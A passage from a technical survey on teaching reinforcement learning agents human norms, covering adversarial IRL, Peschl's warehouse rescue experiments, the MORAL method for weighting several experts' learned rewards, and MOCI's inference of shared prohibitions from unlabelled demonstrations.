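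Fu and colleagues' own tests went well, though. In small random MDPs, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal even after they replaced all the transition probabilities. A policy trained on the reward that could also depend on actions did little better than random behaviour after the same change. In a maze whose wall moved from one side to the other, the agent reached its goal consistently only when trained on the state-only reward. They also learned a reward from the simulated ant and used it to train another ant with two disabled legs. The second ant scored 130 points, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one that reused a policy from GAIL.

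However, the restriction to states can lower performance. On the simulated half-cheetah, with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. The restriction may matter more for norms, since many norms concern actions as well as outcomes. As with the borrowed ladder, a designer would have to add the missing information to the state.

### Rescuing workers and standing on a tile

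Peschl's warehouse is a grid with one goal tile, which could represent a telephone or a fire extinguisher. The robot receives the primary reward $r_0$ for time spent on that tile. Lost workers wander the grid one cell at a time, and the robot rescues them by stepping onto their cells within the 100-step episode, but $r_0$ does not depend on the workers.

The norm of rescuing them comes from ten human demonstrations, in which people mostly steered towards the workers and neglected the goal tile. The agent then maximises

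$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\lambda\big(f(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,r_0(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is linear scalarisation with two objectives, AIRL's reward and the primary one. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent only imitates the demonstrators, and at $\lambda = 0$ it only pursues the tile. Peschl trained a separate agent for a million steps at each of several values of $\lambda$ and tested each agent on 100 episodes. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent rescued people as the demonstrators had and also did well on the primary goal, although nobody had shown it how to do both.

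The demonstrators could ignore the goal tile because the designers had already specified the reward $r_0$, and the agent could learn to collect it through reinforcement learning. They are thus an extreme case of the demonstrators that Noothigattu and colleagues had in mind but did not test, who show the norm well and the task badly.

Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference can't use such demonstrations because it assumes that the demonstrators want the primary reward. If a rescuer never stood on the goal tile, it would infer that standing there is forbidden. Peschl's method instead needs demonstrations that show the norm and as little else as possible. This keeps the learned reward from mixing the norm with the goal, which happened in Pac-Man. But somebody has to stage these demonstrations, because recordings of ordinary working days would show both the norm and the goal.

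### A penalty for behaving unlike the rescuers

We can also interpret the objective in a way that explains what $\lambda$ controls. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, prove that this interpretation holds for several norms at once. With one norm and no discounting, the proof takes three steps.

First, $f$ defines a distribution over trajectories, the one that maximum entropy IRL attributes to the demonstrators:

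$$p_f(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{f(s_t,a_t)}.$$

The agent's policy gives a distribution $\pi(\tau)$ of the same form, with $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ in place of $e^{f(s_t,a_t)}$ and no $Z$.

Next, compare the two by KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi(\tau) - \log p_f(\tau)$ over the agent's trajectories. The starting probabilities and the transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves

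$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_f) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\right] + \log Z.$$

The sum is AIRL's reward with its sign reversed. Finally, substitute this into the objective, drop the constant and divide by $1-\lambda$. The agent is maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_0(s_t,a_t)\right] - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_f).$$

So the agent pursues the goal but is penalized for diverging from the demonstrators. At $\lambda=0.1$, each unit of divergence cancels one ninth of a unit of primary reward.

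If $f$ has reached its optimum, $\log \pi_E$, then $p_f$ is the demonstrators' actual distribution, and the penalty depends on how predictable they were. Suppose a worker is two cells away and a rescuer would walk towards the goal tile only 1% of the time. An agent that always does so incurs a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, per step. Once everybody is safe, the rescuers might wander in all four directions with equal probability. An agent that then heads straight for the tile incurs only $\ln 4$, or 1.4, per step, so it is freer to pursue its own goal where the demonstrators had no consistent purpose.

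But the penalty applies to departures from every regularity in the demonstrations, even those unrelated to a norm. If the rescuers always walked along the left-hand wall out of habit, the agent would be penalised for walking on the right. Treating $f$ as fixed also doesn't match the 2021 experiment, where $f$ kept changing while the agent trained. The discriminator was comparing rescuers who neglected the tile with an agent that was rewarded for standing on it, so the tile helped to tell them apart. If the agent spends half of its steps there and the rescuers 2%, the best discriminator gives a penalty of about $\ln(0.5/0.02)$, or 3.2, for each of those steps. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 that comes to 0.32, which a large enough reward for the tile can outweigh. A much higher $\lambda$ would discourage the agent from doing its job even when there was nobody left to rescue.

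### Fuller tests

The master's thesis *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021) avoids this by separating the two stages. It first uses AIRL to learn $f$ while training an agent only to imitate. It then keeps $f$ fixed and trains new agents on weighted sums of $f$ and the primary reward.

The thesis uses a 6-by-6 warehouse with six workers and episodes of 75 steps. The robot can move, interact with a neighbouring cell to rescue a worker, or do nothing, and it earns 0.1 for each step on the fire extinguisher's tile. The synthetic demonstrations come from an agent that received 1 point per rescue and nothing for the tile. This agent wandered at random after the last rescue.

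Peschl kept all of $f$, including the shaping terms, as the learned reward. The shaping terms should do little harm in the same warehouse, because they cancel along a trajectory even when the designer adds another reward to $f$. They would matter if the robot moved to a building with a different layout.

Fixed-length episodes also prevented the agent from ending an episode early to stop losing points. It might otherwise have done so because the optimal $f$ is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive.

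The first tests varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 2,000. The imitating agent learned to rescue nearly everyone even with 10, but the learned reward was much less sound than the behaviour suggested. With 10 or 50 demonstrations, the discriminator memorised them. Because the workers start in random positions, it could then recognise the agent's steps by layouts that weren't in the demonstrations. The discriminator did no better than chance on the agent's steps only once it had about 500 demonstrations. With fewer, the learned rewards were larger in absolute size and varied widely between training runs, even when the demonstrations were identical.

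That variation makes the balance between norm and goal hard to set. With a weight of about 0.8 on the norm, the agent reliably rescued all six workers and spent the rest of its time at the extinguisher. At 0.85 it spent much less time there, and at 0.75 it no longer rescued everyone. These weights are converted to match the earlier formula, because the thesis attaches $\lambda$ to the goal instead of the norm.

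In the 2021 paper, a weight of 0.1 on the norm was enough. In the thesis, on nearly the same task, the norm needed about 36 times as much weight relative to the goal as it did in the paper, probably because the weight depends on the scale of the learned reward, as in Pac-Man. Peschl warns that a slightly different set of demonstrations could make a carefully chosen $\lambda$ useless. Finding a new one takes a lot of computation, because each value requires training another agent, for six million steps in these tests.

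A hard constraint needs no exchange rate between rescues and time at the extinguisher, but somebody still has to choose the limit on its cost. Peschl argues that this makes a learned constraint more fragile. In the thesis's example, an agent chooses between a safe option with a true cost of 0 and a more rewarding but unacceptable one with a cost of 1, and it has only noisy estimates of these costs. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best limit is halfway between the two costs, and even then the agent chooses correctly only 71% of the time. In 16% of cases the unacceptable option appears to be within the limit, and in the other 13% neither option does, so the agent has no permitted action.

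A weighted sum rules out the last kind of failure because it always ranks some option first, though it can still rank the wrong one first. The thesis also shows that the best policy under a constraint may lie outside the convex coverage set, where no weights can find it. The case for rewards is therefore stronger when the learned norm is noisy and some violations are tolerable than when the agent must never trade the norm away.

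Training a single policy on the combined reward removes the Pac-Man orchestrator's limits on which moves the agent can choose, but, as Peschl acknowledges, it also loses the orchestrator's transparency.

The warehouse is also an easy test of moral behaviour. An episode leaves enough time to rescue every worker and still use the extinguisher, so a good policy hardly has to sacrifice either. Peschl also concedes that a designer could have written the norm down as a point for each rescue. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a norm without being given a feature for it, but a norm that is hard to describe would be a harder test.

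Peschl leaves two problems open. The first is finding a better way to search for good trade-offs than setting $\lambda$ by hand and training an agent for each value. The second is that the method assumes the demonstrated norms are consistent with one another. If half the demonstrators rescued the nearest worker first and the other half always started with the injured, AIRL would fit a single reward to both groups, and that reward might describe neither. MORAL, the method that followed, learns a separate reward for each expert and also learns the weights.

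## Combining experts who disagree: the MORAL method

One warehouse worker may always stop to help lost colleagues, while another always stops to clean up spills. A single reward fitted to recordings of both would describe neither worker. Peschl and colleagues published Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (MORAL) in 2022 to handle such disagreements between experts. The method also removes the need to search for $\lambda$ manually.

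MORAL has two stages. It first runs adversarial IRL separately on each expert's demonstrations, which yields a reward and a policy that imitates the expert. It then trains a single new agent on a weighted sum of the rewards. While the agent trains, a judge picks the better trajectory from pairs the agent produces, and MORAL infers the weights from these choices.

The first stage requires each demonstration to be labelled with the expert who made it. Peschl and colleagues concede that learning a separate reward for every expert may be infeasible with large collections of real recordings. The second stage requires a single judge, whose choices determine how much weight the helper's norm gets relative to the cleaner's. MORAL has no procedure for choosing that judge, and Peschl and colleagues accept that technical methods alone can't determine which values an agent ought to have.

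### Learning the weights from choices

Let $r(\tau) = (f_1(\tau),\dots,f_k(\tau))$ be the total rewards of a trajectory according to the $k$ experts. A designer can add the primary reward as a further component. For given weights $w$, the model of the judge is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_i)}}{e^{w\cdot r(\tau_i)} + e^{w\cdot r(\tau_j)}},$$

where $\tau_i \succ \tau_j$ means that the judge prefers $\tau_i$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It amounts to the maximum entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from.

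Before any questions, the method treats all non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely. After choices $q_1,\dots,q_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid q_1,\dots,q_n) \propto p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(q_t \mid w).$$

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and they start out equally likely. The judge prefers a trajectory worth (0, 1) to one worth (1, 0). Under the weights (0.2, 0.8), the chosen trajectory is worth 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the probability of this choice is $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 0.65. Under (0.8, 0.2), it is about 0.35. Belief in (0.2, 0.8) rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. Each choice of this kind multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.82, so after five in total the odds are about 20 to 1 and the belief is about 0.95.

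Training doesn't have to wait for the weights to become certain, because the agent uses their average. In the example, the average moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.41, 0.59) after one choice and to (0.23, 0.77) after five. The second stage repeats four steps:

1. Draw samples from the current distribution over weights, and use their average to combine the rewards.
2. Train the policy on the combined reward for a fixed number of steps.
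3. Show the judge a pair of trajectories that the agent produced during this training.
4. Update the distribution with the judge's choice.

In their code, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry probability with $\min(1, e^{w\cdot(r(\tau_i)-r(\tau_j))})$, which makes sampling easier. In the example, this gives the same 0.65. But when every plausible set of weights favours the chosen trajectory, the substitute leaves beliefs unchanged, while Bradley–Terry still moves them slightly towards weights that favour that trajectory more strongly.

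The scale of the learned rewards also affects how fast beliefs change. If the two trajectories had been worth (0, 10) and (10, 0), a single choice would have raised the belief to 99.8%, and one careless answer could have all but ruled out the right weights. MORAL therefore divides each learned reward by the size of the return that the expert's imitation policy earns under it:

$$\bar f_i(s,a) = \frac{f_i(s,a)}{|J_i|}, \qquad J_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f_i(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

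Here $\pi_i$ is the policy that imitates expert $i$. Adversarial IRL has already trained it, so the adjustment costs almost nothing.

At the optimum of adversarial IRL, $f_i$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so without discounting $|J_i|$ is the entropy of the expert's behaviour. As a side effect, dividing by $|J_i|$ gives a very predictable expert a large normalised reward, and for a perfectly predictable expert the formula would divide by zero. The judge's choices can correct a moderate imbalance because they depend on what the agent does, not on the size of the numbers. This is also their main advantage over setting $\lambda$ by hand.

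### Choosing which pair to show

The judge's time is limited, so MORAL looks for pairs whose comparison would be informative whichever way it goes. It scores each pair by

$$\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i\mid w)]\Big)$$

and shows the judge the pair with the highest score. Each expectation measures how much of the distribution over weights one of the answers would remove, and the minimum picks out the less informative answer. Scoring every possible pair would take far too long. The method instead samples pairs at random from the agent's recent behaviour and keeps the best one it has come across since the last question.

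This rule, known as volume removal, scores a pointless question comparing two identical trajectories as highly as any other. The two expectations always add up to 1, so the score can't exceed one half, and identical trajectories reach exactly one half. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions*. They give an example of a nearly pointless question, in which a household robot asks whether its user would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

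Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the highest expected information gain, which is high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find it easy. In the example with two sets of weights, comparing (1, 0) with (0, 1) yields about 0.06 bits of information and comparing two identical trajectories yields none, although volume removal scores both questions at one half. They tested the two rules on 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

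Peschl and colleagues used volume removal despite this flaw. Their random search makes exact duplicates unlikely, though near-duplicates can still score well. If their code also uses the substitute probability in the query rule, two identical trajectories score zero and the flaw disappears.

### What the combined policy minimises

The previous method's objective turned out to penalise an agent for diverging from one group of demonstrators. Peschl and colleagues prove the same for several experts. Let $p_i$ be the distribution over trajectories that maximum entropy IRL attributes to expert $i$, and let the weights be fixed, non-negative and add up to 1. Then the policy that maximises

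$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t w\cdot r(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

is also the policy that minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)$.

The proof starts from the formula for a single expert, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \log\pi - f_i] + \log Z_i$. Multiplying by $w_i$ and adding over the experts gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \sum_i w_i f_i(s_t,a_t)\right] + \sum_i w_i\log Z_i.$$

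The term $\log\pi$ keeps a coefficient of 1 because the weights add up to 1. The last sum doesn't depend on the policy, and the rest is the objective with its sign reversed, so minimising the whole expression maximises the objective.

In a deterministic environment, the combined agent that achieves the minimum gives each trajectory a probability proportional to $\prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i}$, a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. This mean can make a compromise the most likely choice, which Glazier and colleagues found that ordinary averages can never do. In their example of two policies that rank three actions in opposite orders, the geometric mean with equal weights gives the middle action 37% and each of the others 32%. Multiplying probabilities favours options that both experts find tolerable, since an option that either would almost never take gets a low product.

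The theorem describes an idealised version of the algorithm. In practice the weights don't have to add to 1, the method rescales the rewards, and Peschl and colleagues multiply the entropy term by 0.25 in their experiments. If the agent also has a primary reward, it pursues that reward and the divergences act as a penalty, as they did with a single norm. Because the rewards enter as a weighted sum, the judge can only steer the agent to policies in the convex coverage set.

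### The Emergency and Delivery experiments

No people took part in either of the experiments. Trained agents produced the demonstrations, and fixed rules answered the agent's questions.

Emergency is the 6-by-6 warehouse from Peschl's thesis. One expert, who only rescued people, supplied 50 demonstrations. The judge answered 25 questions over six million training steps. It always preferred the trajectory with more rescues and broke ties in favour of more time at the extinguisher. The trained agent rescued 5.76 workers on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. With only ten questions, the agent still rescued people consistently but spent less time at the extinguisher.

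Strictly speaking, no weighted sum can express the judge's rule, because no amount of time at the extinguisher makes up for a lost worker. But the primary reward is at most 7.5 points per episode, so a large enough weight on rescues has the same effect here.

The result is more encouraging because the rewards learned from 50 demonstrations varied so much between training runs in the thesis. MORAL fits the weights to whatever reward it has learned, and the judge can give the same kind of answers every time.

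Delivery is a harder test, on a 16-by-16 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each package it delivers to one of 12 locations. The grid also contains people who need help, dirty tiles, and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. An episode lasts only 50 steps, which is too few to do everything. One expert helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both tried to avoid the vases. The agent combined their rewards with the delivery reward.

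The judge had a target ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1, and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to it. Peschl and colleagues trained a separate agent for every combination of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, using 25 questions per agent. Most agents matched their ratios closely, and few were worse than another agent on all three counts.

This judge looks only at proportions, so it would prefer an agent that makes three deliveries, helps one person and cleans one tile to an agent that does nine, four and four. The agents still didn't settle for doing little, because any positive weights reward them for doing more. The experiment shows that MORAL can find a requested balance even when the judge doesn't follow the model the method assumes.

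Agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased. The delivery reward does not penalise broken vases, so giving it more weight reduced the influence of the experts' shared concern for them. With suitable weights, some agents delivered a reasonable number of packages without breaking any vases.

### Comparison with learning from preferences alone

Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. As in MORAL, a judge compares pairs of trajectories, but DRLHP uses these comparisons to train a neural network that supplies the entire reward. The table gives the results in Emergency.

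| | MORAL | DRLHP |
|---|---|---|
| Workers rescued, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons by the judge | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 0 |
| Knows the primary reward | Yes | No |

DRLHP learned to rescue people but largely neglected the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues suggest that its single network may forget about the extinguisher as it learns more about rescues.

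The ratio of 1,000 comparisons to 25 is a poor measure of efficiency because DRLHP had to learn what rescuing and extinguishing are worth from comparisons alone, while MORAL started with a reward for each and only had to learn two weights. Peschl and colleagues gave DRLHP extra comparisons to make up for this, and concede that MORAL has a theoretical advantage in Delivery because it can use prior knowledge and conflicting demonstrations.

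In Delivery, DRLHP received 5,000 comparisons for each of three target ratios. It came loosely near the ratios but was not Pareto-optimal, and for two of the ratios it didn't learn to avoid vases. Peschl and colleagues suspect this was because trajectories with few broken vases were rarely compared. The test also favoured MORAL by design, because its judge preferred trajectories whose results were closest to those MORAL had already achieved, so the best DRLHP could do was match them.

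These comparisons do support the narrower conclusion that if a designer already has a reward for the task and recordings of people following the norms, it is wasteful to ignore them and ask a judge about everything.

### Random questions and unreliable answers

To see whether the choice of questions matters, Peschl and colleagues repeated the Delivery experiment with pairs picked at random. With MORAL's own questions, the agents got closer to the target ratios as the number of questions grew. Random questions helped much less, and 50 of them gave worse results than 25. They think this is because the pairs come from the agent's current behaviour, which is often too uniform for a random pair to differ much.

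They also replaced some of the answers to 50 questions with random ones. Agents strayed much further from their targets when 10% of the answers were random, and further increases did less additional damage. Even with 30% random answers, MORAL's questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers. A random answer is right half the time, so about 15% of the answers were wrong in that case.

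*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated several other ways people can be unreliable. Chosen questions kept their advantage over random ones when people occasionally gave wrong answers, as in the MORAL test. When the preferences themselves fluctuated from one question to the next, the advantage remained only if the fluctuations were small. It disappeared when the assumed model of the person was badly wrong. Chosen questions could do worse than random ones if preferences changed drastically and there were many features to weigh, because each new question depends on answers that no longer apply. MORAL could therefore lose much of what it gains by selecting its questions if a judge's moral views shift during training.

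A judge may also be unable to say which trajectory is better, for instance when one helps more people and the other breaks fewer vases. MORAL requires the judge to pick one anyway. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge answer "incomparable" and treat that answer as information about where objectives conflict. Their method has to infer the objectives from the comparisons, which makes fitting much harder. MORAL avoids this difficulty because it has already learned a reward for each objective from the demonstrations.

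### The vase test

A judge who can steer an agent can also steer it toward harm. Peschl and colleagues tested this without the delivery reward, using only the rewards of the helper and the cleaner, who disagreed about what to do but both avoided vases. A hostile judge then answered 25 questions, always preferring the trajectory with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell over three training runs.

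The judge failed because it could only choose how to weight the two rewards. Both discouraged breaking vases, and the weights couldn't be negative, so no mixture rewarded breaking them. DRLHP would lack this protection, since its reward comes entirely from the judge.

Peschl and colleagues state that the protection holds only if every reward in the mixture leads to safe behaviour. The delivery reward doesn't, and the main experiment included it in the mixture, so a hostile judge could have got more vases broken just by favouring deliveries. The protection also depends on the experts, because a norm that only one of them follows has no effect if the judge gives that expert no weight.

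Even their condition isn't quite enough. Suppose that the helper's reward gives 1 point for each person helped, the cleaner's gives 1 for each tile cleaned, and both subtract 2 for a broken vase. The agent has three routes:

| Route | People helped | Tiles cleaned | Vases broken | Helper's reward | Cleaner's reward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
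| South | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Past the vase | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best route under each expert's reward is safe, but the best route under an equal mixture of the two breaks a vase. In the maximum entropy model, each expert would take that route less than 2% of the time, while the combined agent would take it 58% of the time. The geometric mean favours routes that both experts can tolerate, and here each expert prefers breaking a vase to taking the other's favourite route. A hostile judge could cause this just by asking for a fair balance between the experts.

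No non-negative weights could make the agent prefer a route that breaks a vase if there were always another route that breaks none and is better according to both experts. This condition may well have held in the test, where the agent could usually walk around a vase. It is less likely to hold for norms that the agent can follow only by doing worse on its other goals, and those are the norms that most need protection. A hard constraint against breaking vases would not depend on which routes are available.

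### What later studies have done with MORAL

The original experiments used small grids. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt MORAL for simulated robots with continuous movements and used it as a baseline for their own method. They gave it 5,000 questions and a more efficient training algorithm than the original. MORAL improved early on in two of the tasks, but with a one-legged hopping robot its performance peaked midway through training and then steadily declined. They attribute the decline to the fixed rewards. Once the agent behaves in ways the demonstrations didn't cover, the learned rewards may be wrong, and nothing corrects them. They also report that the learned weights collapsed in the half-cheetah task.

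LEMUR collects comparisons from several teachers throughout training and keeps relearning a separate reward for each. It did better than MORAL in all four tasks, but the experiment has two weaknesses. LEMUR trains six policies and scores each teacher on whichever policy suits that teacher best, while MORAL has only one policy for both teachers. The rebuilt MORAL also used rewards that depend only on the state, unlike the original. In the hopping and half-cheetah tasks, one objective is to save energy, and energy use depends on the robot's actions, so a state-only reward can at best capture it indirectly. The decline is still a warning for anyone who wants to use MORAL outside a small grid. Peschl and colleagues had themselves found that agents did worse when trained from scratch on the learned rewards, apparently because those rewards were entangled with the policy that adversarial IRL had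 trained alongside them.

Because MORAL produces a single policy, a user who changes priorities has to train the agent further. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) counts MORAL among the methods that adapt an agent to people's values, but proposes that the agent first learn a set of policies with different trade-offs and then switch between them according to the user's reactions, such as facial expressions. Such an agent could adjust quickly and serve several users in turn. However, reactions are harder to interpret than answers to a question, and the agent has to misbehave before anyone can react. The paper presents a framework and reports no experiments.

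Related methods now personalise language models by learning weights from comparisons. *AMPLe* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) infers a user's weights in this way, according to *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). The 2026 paper itself uses comparisons on several objectives to train the model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes each user's taste as a weighted sum of base rewards. Unlike MORAL, which learns base rewards from demonstrations, its method learns them from the comparisons of many users. It then chooses questions to find a new user's weights. In the paper's tests, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

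They also tested the method with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers, and the system then adapted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to that person's weights. In 15 further comparisons per person, the volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). People can evidently make such comparisons consistently enough for a system to learn useful weights from very few comparisons. But these weights concerned tastes such as length and formality, and preferring short answers doesn't violate anyone else's norms.

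## Separating shared prohibitions from personal preferences

MORAL needs each demonstration to be labelled with the expert who gave it, and each reward it learns mixes that expert's norms with their personal preferences. Traffic camera recordings have no such labels, and they show thousands of cars whose drivers want different things but must obey the same laws. In May 2026, Shah and colleagues published Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), a method that infers from such recordings which states are forbidden to everyone and what each kind of driver wants.

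The method treats norms as shared between people and preferences as varying from person to person. People seem to reason similarly. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes experiments in which laypeople inferred norms from others' behaviour. A Bayesian model that treats norms as shared constraints predicted their judgements very well, although the results in one scenario were inconclusive.

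### Several kinds of expert, one set of prohibitions

MOCI assumes that there are $K$ types of expert. Type $k$ produces a share $\rho_k$ of the demonstrations and has its own linear weights $w_k$, but the set $C$ of forbidden states is the same for all types. Under the maximum entropy model, $N$ trajectories that stay out of $C$ have the log-likelihood

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,\frac{e^{w_k\cdot f(\tau_i)}}{Z(w_k,C)}.$$

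The inner sum is needed because the type that produced each trajectory is unknown. The learner could fit each type's weights by ordinary maximum entropy IRL if the types were known, and could work out each trajectory's probable type if the weights were known. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical technique, starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

Using EM to group demonstrations by intention goes back to Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. They group trajectories rather than people, because the same driver may want to reach the shop safely one day and rush to a meeting the next. In one test, they gave their algorithm 12 walks across a grid with puddles, five by an expert who avoided the puddles and seven by one who ignored them. It grouped them correctly and divided the ambiguous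 walks between groups. In another test, a person imitated four kinds of motorway driver, including one who hit every car. When the learner had to act for one of these drivers, it did better by grouping the earlier recordings than by ignoring them or treating them all as one driver's.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method has no prohibitions, so it can only describe avoiding puddles as a taste. MOCI adds prohibitions in the fifth of these steps:

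1. Start with no prohibitions, equal shares and random weights. List every state that no demonstration visits as a candidate.
2. For each trajectory, compute the probability $q_{ik}$ that type $k$ produced it.
3. Set each type's share to the average of its probabilities.
4. Move each type's weights a small step in the direction $\sum_i q_{ik}\big(f(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}[f(\tau)\mid w_k, C]\big)$.
5. Forbid the candidate that would raise the log-likelihood most. Repeat until the best remaining candidate would raise it by no more than a set threshold.
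6. Return to step 2, and stop when the log-likelihood settles.

If scenery-loving drivers take the coast road 80% of the time, hurried drivers take it 10% of the time, and the two types are equally common, then the probability that a coast-road trip was made by a scenery-lover is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Step 4 is the usual maximum entropy update, except that this trip counts as 0.89 of a trip for scenery-lovers and 0.11 of a trip for hurried drivers.

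The fifth step extends the score from Scobee and Sastry's maximum likelihood constraint inference. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an expert of type $k$ would enter the candidate state if it were allowed. A ban multiplies the probability of that type's remaining trajectories by $1/(1-p_k)$, so it raises the log-likelihood by

$$\Delta L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{q_{ik}}{1-p_k}.$$

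Most of the evidence that a place is off limits comes from the types of people who would otherwise go there. Suppose that, without a ban, hurried drivers would cross a bridge on 60% of their trips and scenery-lovers on 5%, and that none of ten observed trips, five by each type, crosses it. A learner that distinguishes the types calculates that a ban makes the data $2.5^5 \times 1.05^5$, or roughly 126, times as probable. A learner that applies the average rate of 32.5% to every driver gets a factor of 51. Separating the types strengthens the case for a ban, but both learners would probably reach the same conclusion.

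### Grass-lovers and rock-lovers

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a grid with grass, rocks and water. Both kinds of expert dislike water, but one likes grass and dislikes rocks, while the other likes rocks and dislikes grass. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, MOCI recovered both sets of preferences with the correct signs.

It also forbade some open cells. No expert had visited these cells, because MOCI considers only unvisited ones. An open cell can go unvisited by chance, and how often this happens depends on the number of demonstrations and the threshold in step 5.

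Shah and colleagues apply the threshold to the average gain per trajectory, so for a single type it works as it does in Scobee and Sastry's method. With a threshold of $d$, MOCI bans an empty cell only if it expects more than a share $1-e^{-d}$ of trajectories to cross it. An open cell exactly at the threshold stays empty in $N$ trajectories with probability $e^{-Nd}$. For the four thresholds that Shah and colleagues tried, this gives:

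| Threshold | Share of trajectories expected to cross the cell | Chance that an open cell stays empty in 20 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.005% |
| 2.0 | 86% | almost zero |

Their results on a 5-by-5 grid fit this calculation. The rate of false prohibitions was highest with a single demonstration, fell as they added more, and was lowest with the threshold of 2.0. But a learner with that threshold bans only cells that nearly every expert should have crossed, so it will miss most real prohibitions. The test did not measure these misses because it counted only false prohibitions.

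The published pseudocode compares the threshold with the total gain instead of the average, which lowers the effective threshold by a factor of 20 when there are 20 trajectories. Anyone who reimplements the method should also check this step.

When Shah and colleagues enlarged the grid from 25 cells to 100 and kept the 20 trajectories, the rate of false prohibitions per open cell rose only slightly. Even a constant rate would mean about four times as many false prohibitions on the larger grid.

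Shah and colleagues warn that with a low threshold, MOCI can also mistake a cell that the experts merely disliked for a forbidden one. The order of the steps increases this risk. In the first round the weights are still almost random, and step 5 adds every prohibition that passes the threshold before MOCI updates the weights again. If the random weights happen to make water attractive, MOCI forbids the water cells that no expert visited, because the weights predict visits there. No later step removes a prohibition, even after the weights show that nobody likes water.

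A better starting point for EM would help. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first groups the demonstrations by their features, so the initial weights already reflect what the experts did. Another simple precaution would be to introduce prohibitions only after the weights have settled.

False prohibitions can also appear at the edge of the area the demonstrations cover. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends Scobee and Sastry's method to uncertain outcomes, the first five constraints the algorithm found in a grid world were real. The sixth was a false one on the border of the demonstrated area, and the remaining real constraints lay beyond it. This mistake is easy to make because a barrier at the border would also explain why no demonstration went further.

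Differences in the experts' preferences reduce these errors. Experts who prefer rock walk over cells that those who prefer grass avoid, and a single visit rules a cell out as a candidate prohibition. In the puddle grid, a learner that watched only the expert who avoided puddles might conclude that they were forbidden, but the other expert walks through them, which shows that they are allowed. The learner doesn't need to know which expert is which. Demonstrations of more varied tasks help in the same way, as discussed later.

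### What accounts for the lead over older methods

Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with the 2021 version of maximum likelihood constraint inference and with ICRL, the neural-network method, on a 5-by-5 grid. The constraint error is the mean squared difference between the true and inferred constraints. If each cell is labelled either constrained or unconstrained, this error equals the fraction of cells the method gets wrong.

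| Method | Constraint error | Run time (MOCI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MOCI | 0.027 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood constraint inference | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| ICRL | 0.36 | 13 |

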